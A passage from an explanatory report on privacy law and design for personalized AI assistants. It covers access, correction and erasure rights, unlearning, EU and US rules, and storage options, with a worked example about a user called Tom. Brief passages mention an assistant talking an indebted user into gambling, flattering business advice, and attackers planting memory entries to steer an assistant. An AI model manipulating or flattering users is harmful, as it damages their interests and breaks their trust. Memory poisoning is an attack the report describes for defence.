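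The CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the system actually used their data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow either. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule generally denying access that would compromise trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

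Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Where a contract or consent allows them, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. A company can't avoid these rules just by leaving the final step to somebody else. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the CJEU treated a credit score as a decision in itself when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

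Tom may have no right to an explanation of his assistant's answers, because a restaurant suggestion or a warmer tone would not normally count as a qualifying decision. He still has a right to a copy of his data, which doesn't depend on any decision.

A good reply would list the choices the company used and describe in words the main contrasts the vector captures, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with GPT-4. It would also show the system's predictions for some sample questions and how they would change without particular choices, since users would learn more from these than from the formula. Suppose Tom picked four answers in favour of stricter immigration rules. If the answers in each pair differed by one unit in that direction and PReF's penalty β is 1, the model gives a 74% probability that he would pick another such answer. Without two of the four choices, the probability falls to 66%, and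 without any of them it is 50%.

The reply should also include any labels or scores the company has derived from the vector, what it uses them for and who has received them. But answering the request could harm Tom's privacy, because describing the vector in words may create a political profile of him. The company can reduce this risk by calculating the predictions when Tom opens the page and not storing them.

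Access requests also help outsiders study these systems. Dash and colleagues could audit ChatGPT's memories only because users had asked for their own records. According to Bird & Bird's *The Data Omnibus*, the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would let a company refuse or charge for requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. The company would have to justify the refusal, but it might argue that a request made to help a researcher was abusive.

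### Correcting an opinion that Tom doesn't hold

Tom objects when he sees the prediction about immigration, because he picked those answers to understand the other side. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but this right is hard to apply to an inferred opinion. According to *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (2024), a person requesting a correction must supply objectively verifiable evidence that the new data is accurate. Nobody can verify a prediction about future behaviour in advance, and subjective data, such as data about emotions, can't be proven objectively. Many people also don't know that an inference exists, because companies treat inferences as trade secrets.

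The company could tell Tom that it only estimated a 74% chance that he would choose a certain kind of answer, and never claimed to know his opinion. That estimate may be sound given his clicks. Tom's case is stronger if the company has turned the prediction into a label such as "favours stricter immigration rules", because he knows his own opinion better than the company does, even if he can't prove it.

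Changing one of the 16 numbers won't work, because no single number stands for immigration. The company could instead make the smallest change to the vector that brings the prediction to 50%. In the shorter vector (1.2, −0.8, 1.0), the numbers stand for detail, informality and support for stricter rules. If the two test statements differ by (0, −0.5, 1.5), the score is 1.9. The smallest correction gives (1.2, −0.42, −0.14), which almost halves Tom's recorded dislike of informality, although he never complained about that. If the statements match in style, the difference is (0, 0, 1.5) and the correction changes only the third number.

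Neither correction will last if the system refits the vector from the same clicks the next day. The company has to delete the four choices or store Tom's correction as a limit on future fits. Deleting them is simpler, and it lets Tom reject the opinion on immigration attributed to him without having to state his own.

Text records are much easier to correct. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026) point out that an assistant's memories are usually kept in searchable storage, not in the model's weights. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend, and the assistant concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. The user can find and delete that entry if the product shows it.

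Tom could also object to the company's use of his data. If the company relies on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for that use, it would then have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue. The right to take data to a competitor is less useful. It covers data that a person provided, which regulators take to include records of what the person did, but not conclusions the company drew. Tom could therefore take his clicks but not his vector, though he would lose little because the vector wouldn't work with another company's φ.

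### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data, because people have weaker rights over what a company concludes about them than over what they told it. They propose a new right covering inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and inferences that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain why its data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant to its purpose, and whether its methods are reliable. People could then challenge an inference and supply more information, although the company would not have to change its conclusion.

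Germany once had a similar rule for credit scoring. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and it barred companies from basing a prediction on someone's address alone.

Under this right, a chatbot company that wanted to predict users' political party from their taste in prose would have to show that the link was reliable and justify basing a political label on a preference for formal answers. The right would offer less protection against an unlabelled vector, because the company could say it had drawn no conclusion about anybody's politics. In that case, the right might apply only when somebody trained a classifier on the vectors.

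Wachter and Mittelstadt expect objections based on trade secrets, intellectual property and the freedom to run a business. The CJEU's approach to trade secrets in the Austrian case partly addresses these objections, since a regulator or court can examine information withheld from the public. It is harder for a company to prove that an inference about religion is reliable, because it would have to collect data on some users' actual religion to check.

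In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz argues that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. On this view, if Tom willingly gave the company his clicks, it would not violate his privacy by working out his politics from them.

The principle is plausible when a friend notices what Tom orders at lunch. It gives less support to a company that infers the politics of a million people, stores the results and acts on them. Even if drawing an inference is harmless, the law can restrict storing and using it. It is also debatable whether the company obtained the clicks legitimately for this purpose if it told users it was collecting them only to improve its answers.

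Some of the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt described has closed since 2019. The CJEU has extended the protection of sensitive data to traits a company didn't mean to reveal, and has recognized a right to an explanation. People still have no clear right to challenge an inference before anyone uses it in an important decision.

### Deleting a user

Tom can demand erasure if he withdraws his consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data, if it no longer needs the data, or if he successfully objects to their use. The company can delete the vector with one database command, but it also has to delete his text profile, memories, adapter and backups, as well as the recorded choices, from which it could compute the same vector again. If it has shared the data, it must tell the recipients about the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In California,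 the right to deletion covers information a business collected from the person, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover an inferred vector.

Removing Tom's influence from the shared function φ is more difficult, because everyone's choices shaped the same weights. The right to erasure applies to φ only if its weights contain personal data. Retraining φ without Tom's choices would remove his influence, but doing this for every request would be expensive. A cheaper method divides users into groups and trains a separate model on each group's data. With a million users in 100 equal groups, one request means retraining one model on about 10,000 people's data. But 100 requests from randomly chosen users would affect about 63 of the groups, so the company would still have to redo most of the training. Each model also learns from fewer people. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights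 to reduce one person's influence, but they don't guarantee that it is removed.

*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system that keeps personal data out of the shared weights, so the company can remove a user by deleting one folder. The system has a fixed language model and four shared adapters, for security, code, data and general tasks. Everything specific to a user is in the folder, which takes up 2 to 5 megabytes and contains a vector that favours certain shared adapters, some vectors that steer the model's style, and a small personal adapter.

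Schneider and colleagues tested this on two small models, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with four invented users and 20 prompts. They checked whether answers written without the folder had similar word patterns to earlier unpersonalized answers. The patterns were similar enough to pass in 82% of comparisons for Phi and 89% for Llama.

The 11–18% of cases that did not pass most likely reflect the randomness in how a language model writes, not failed deletions, because both sets of answers came from the same weights without the user's folder. The pass rate also depends heavily on how much difference the test allows, dropping to 24% for Phi and 17% for Llama at half the chosen allowance. The reason to believe that deletion is complete is the system's design, and the test mainly checks that the software leaves the folder out.

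The experiment provides less evidence about the quality of personalization. Schneider and colleagues measured quality by keyword counts and the overlap between answers, and no real users judged the results. The four invented users also had different specialities, which made them easy to distinguish.

A company also can't add this design to a model already trained on users' data, and updating the base model means rebuilding every personal adapter. A thief could get all the personal data the system holds on a user by stealing one folder, and could load it into a copy of the base model, which in this experiment anyone can download. The shared parts also don't learn from users. PReF could work the same way if its φ came from paid annotators or simulated people, as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Deleting λ and the recorded choices would then remove the user's data from the system,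 but φ might never learn tastes that appear only among real users.

Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A year later it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The European Data Protection Board has said that European regulators can also order a company to erase an unlawfully trained AI model. Such orders remove the benefit of breaking the law, but they also take the model away from everyone who uses it. An individual can complain to a regulator but can't compel it to order a deletion.

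### Bans on harmful uses

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans cover effects as well as aims, so a company can't defend itself merely by saying that training produced the manipulation by accident. However, the bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

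An assistant that talks a user in debt into gambling could breach the EU AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A betting advert shown at two in the morning is a less clear case, because the Act does not treat ordinary lawful advertising as manipulation in itself. Flattery about a business plan would probably not breach the bans unless it led to serious losses. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but no regulator appears to have fined the maker of an AI assistant under these bans.

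Since October 2025, the EU's political advertising regulation has allowed online political advertisers to target people with personal data only if the company using the data collected it from those people and they explicitly agreed to that use. The regulation also forbids profiling with special category data, such as political opinions, even with consent. A campaign therefore couldn't choose its audience using preference vectors that reveal political opinions. The regulation would not cover a chatbot that mirrors its users' politics, because that isn't advertising.

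Regulators have so far relied mainly on data protection law to act against chatbots. Two Italian cases are examples, though neither concerned a learned preference vector. In 2023, Italy's regulator temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT returned after the company gave people more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. In 2025, the same regulator fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because it had no valid legal ground for processing users' data and no effective age checks.

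The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection varies by state. States including Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut let people opt out of profiling used for important decisions, such as those on loans or jobs. From January 2027, California rules will give people the right to notice, to access and, with exceptions, to opt out when technology largely replaces human judgement in such decisions. Under these rules, advertising doesn't count as an important decision.

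Minnesota goes further than most states, and since July 2025 has let people question the result of profiling used in an important decision about them. They can also learn the reason for the result and, where feasible, what they could have done to get a different one. If the data were inaccurate, they can have the decision reconsidered. The right to learn the reason resembles the explanation the CJEU described, but Minnesota's rules, like those of other states, do little about a profile that only shapes a chatbot's answers.

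### Designs that hold less

A company can avoid some of these problems by not holding the record. If Tom's vector stays on his phone, nobody can query it together with a million others, and a buyer of the company doesn't get it. The phone still needs a way to use it. If the server writes eight answers and the phone picks one, the company pays for eight answers for each one Tom reads, and the phone must keep its pick secret. If the phone instead adds a text profile to each question, the company receives the profile. Local storage doesn't protect Tom from someone who can unlock his phone, such as a controlling partner.

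Profiles that users can read and edit help most against mistakes. They can also reveal tampering. Loomba and Leong warn that attackers may try to plant entries in an assistant's memory that influence its later behaviour. This protection depends on users checking their profiles, and on the company not keeping a separate preference vector that the edits don't change. Correcting a profile also makes it more useful to anyone who steals it.

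A group-level model stores only which of several typical users someone most resembles. With eight groups, the record needs 3 bits, compared with 512 for 16 32-bit numbers, so it can't describe anyone in detail. But a small record can still be sensitive. In Sorensen and colleagues' work on survey answers, two groups were enough to separate most conservatives from most liberals. A company would therefore have to check what its groups correspond to. People who fit none of the groups would also get worse answers.

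Excluding topics such as religion, politics and health from learning deals with sensitive data more directly, but its success depends on the filter. Suppose Tom makes 200 political choices, all on the same side, and the filter catches 95% of them. The remaining ten are enough for the earlier model to predict his next choice with 84% probability. Despite its training, ChatGPT saved sensitive information about many of the users whose memories Dash and colleagues audited. A strict filter would also frustrate a Muslim user who wants the assistant to remember to suggest halal recipes.

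None of these designs stops a company from using what it still knows against the user. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty of loyalty that would require companies to act in the best interests of the people whose data they hold. It could cover the late-night betting advert and the flattering business advice even when the data use was lawful. Lina Khan and David Pozen, criticizing a similar proposal, argue that such a duty conflicts with what a company funded by advertising owes its shareholders. Courts would also have to decide what loyalty requires when a user asks for encouragement but would benefit more from criticism.

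The duty would do little to protect users if a new owner could ignore it. US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information when a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer, but companies can write policies that allow it, and Character.AI said its policy did. A stronger rule would make the buyer ask each user for permission and delete the records of those who don't reply. Creditors would probably get less money, and some users would lose years of conversations because they missed an email. The rule would also need to cover a buyer who buys the company's shares, since the records then stay with the same company.

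The caterer can still infer Tom's diet from the lunches his assistant orders, wherever the record is stored and whoever owns it. The company could limit which parts of the record the assistant uses for each outside task, so that it ignores Tom's diet when it buys a printer. This limit wouldn't hide his diet from the caterer. It is also hard to apply when the record is stored as a vector, because one number can affect choices about both food and printers.

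The table compares the main options.

| Option | Harm it reduces | Where it works best | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Hidden reuse for adverts or credit | All user models | Vague purposes; laws that give police access |
| Minimization and time limits | Surveillance, theft | All user models | Less accurate personalization |
| Access with sample predictions | Secret profiling | Vectors, adapters | May create a readable profile |
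| Correction | Wrong inferences | Text profiles, memories | Hard to prove; vectors need refitting |
| Right to reasonable inferences | Invasive or unreliable labels | Labels drawn from any model | Not yet law; testing needs sensitive data |
| Separate user files | Data that survive deletion | Vectors, adapters | Shared parts learn less; one file to steal |
| Bans on manipulation and political profiling | Manipulation | All user models | High threshold; hard to detect |
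| Storage on the device | Mass surveillance, sale | Vectors | More computing; access to the phone |
| Group-level models | Detailed profiling | Vectors | Groups may follow politics |
| Excluded topics | Sensitive inferences | Memories | Missed entries; less useful answers |
| Duty of loyalty | Manipulation, sycophancy | All user models | Vague; conflicts with advertising |
| Limits on sale in insolvency | Transfer to an unknown owner | All user models | Lower price; lost accounts |
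| Limits on use in outside tasks | Inference by outsiders | Text profiles, memories | Can't hide what the task requires |
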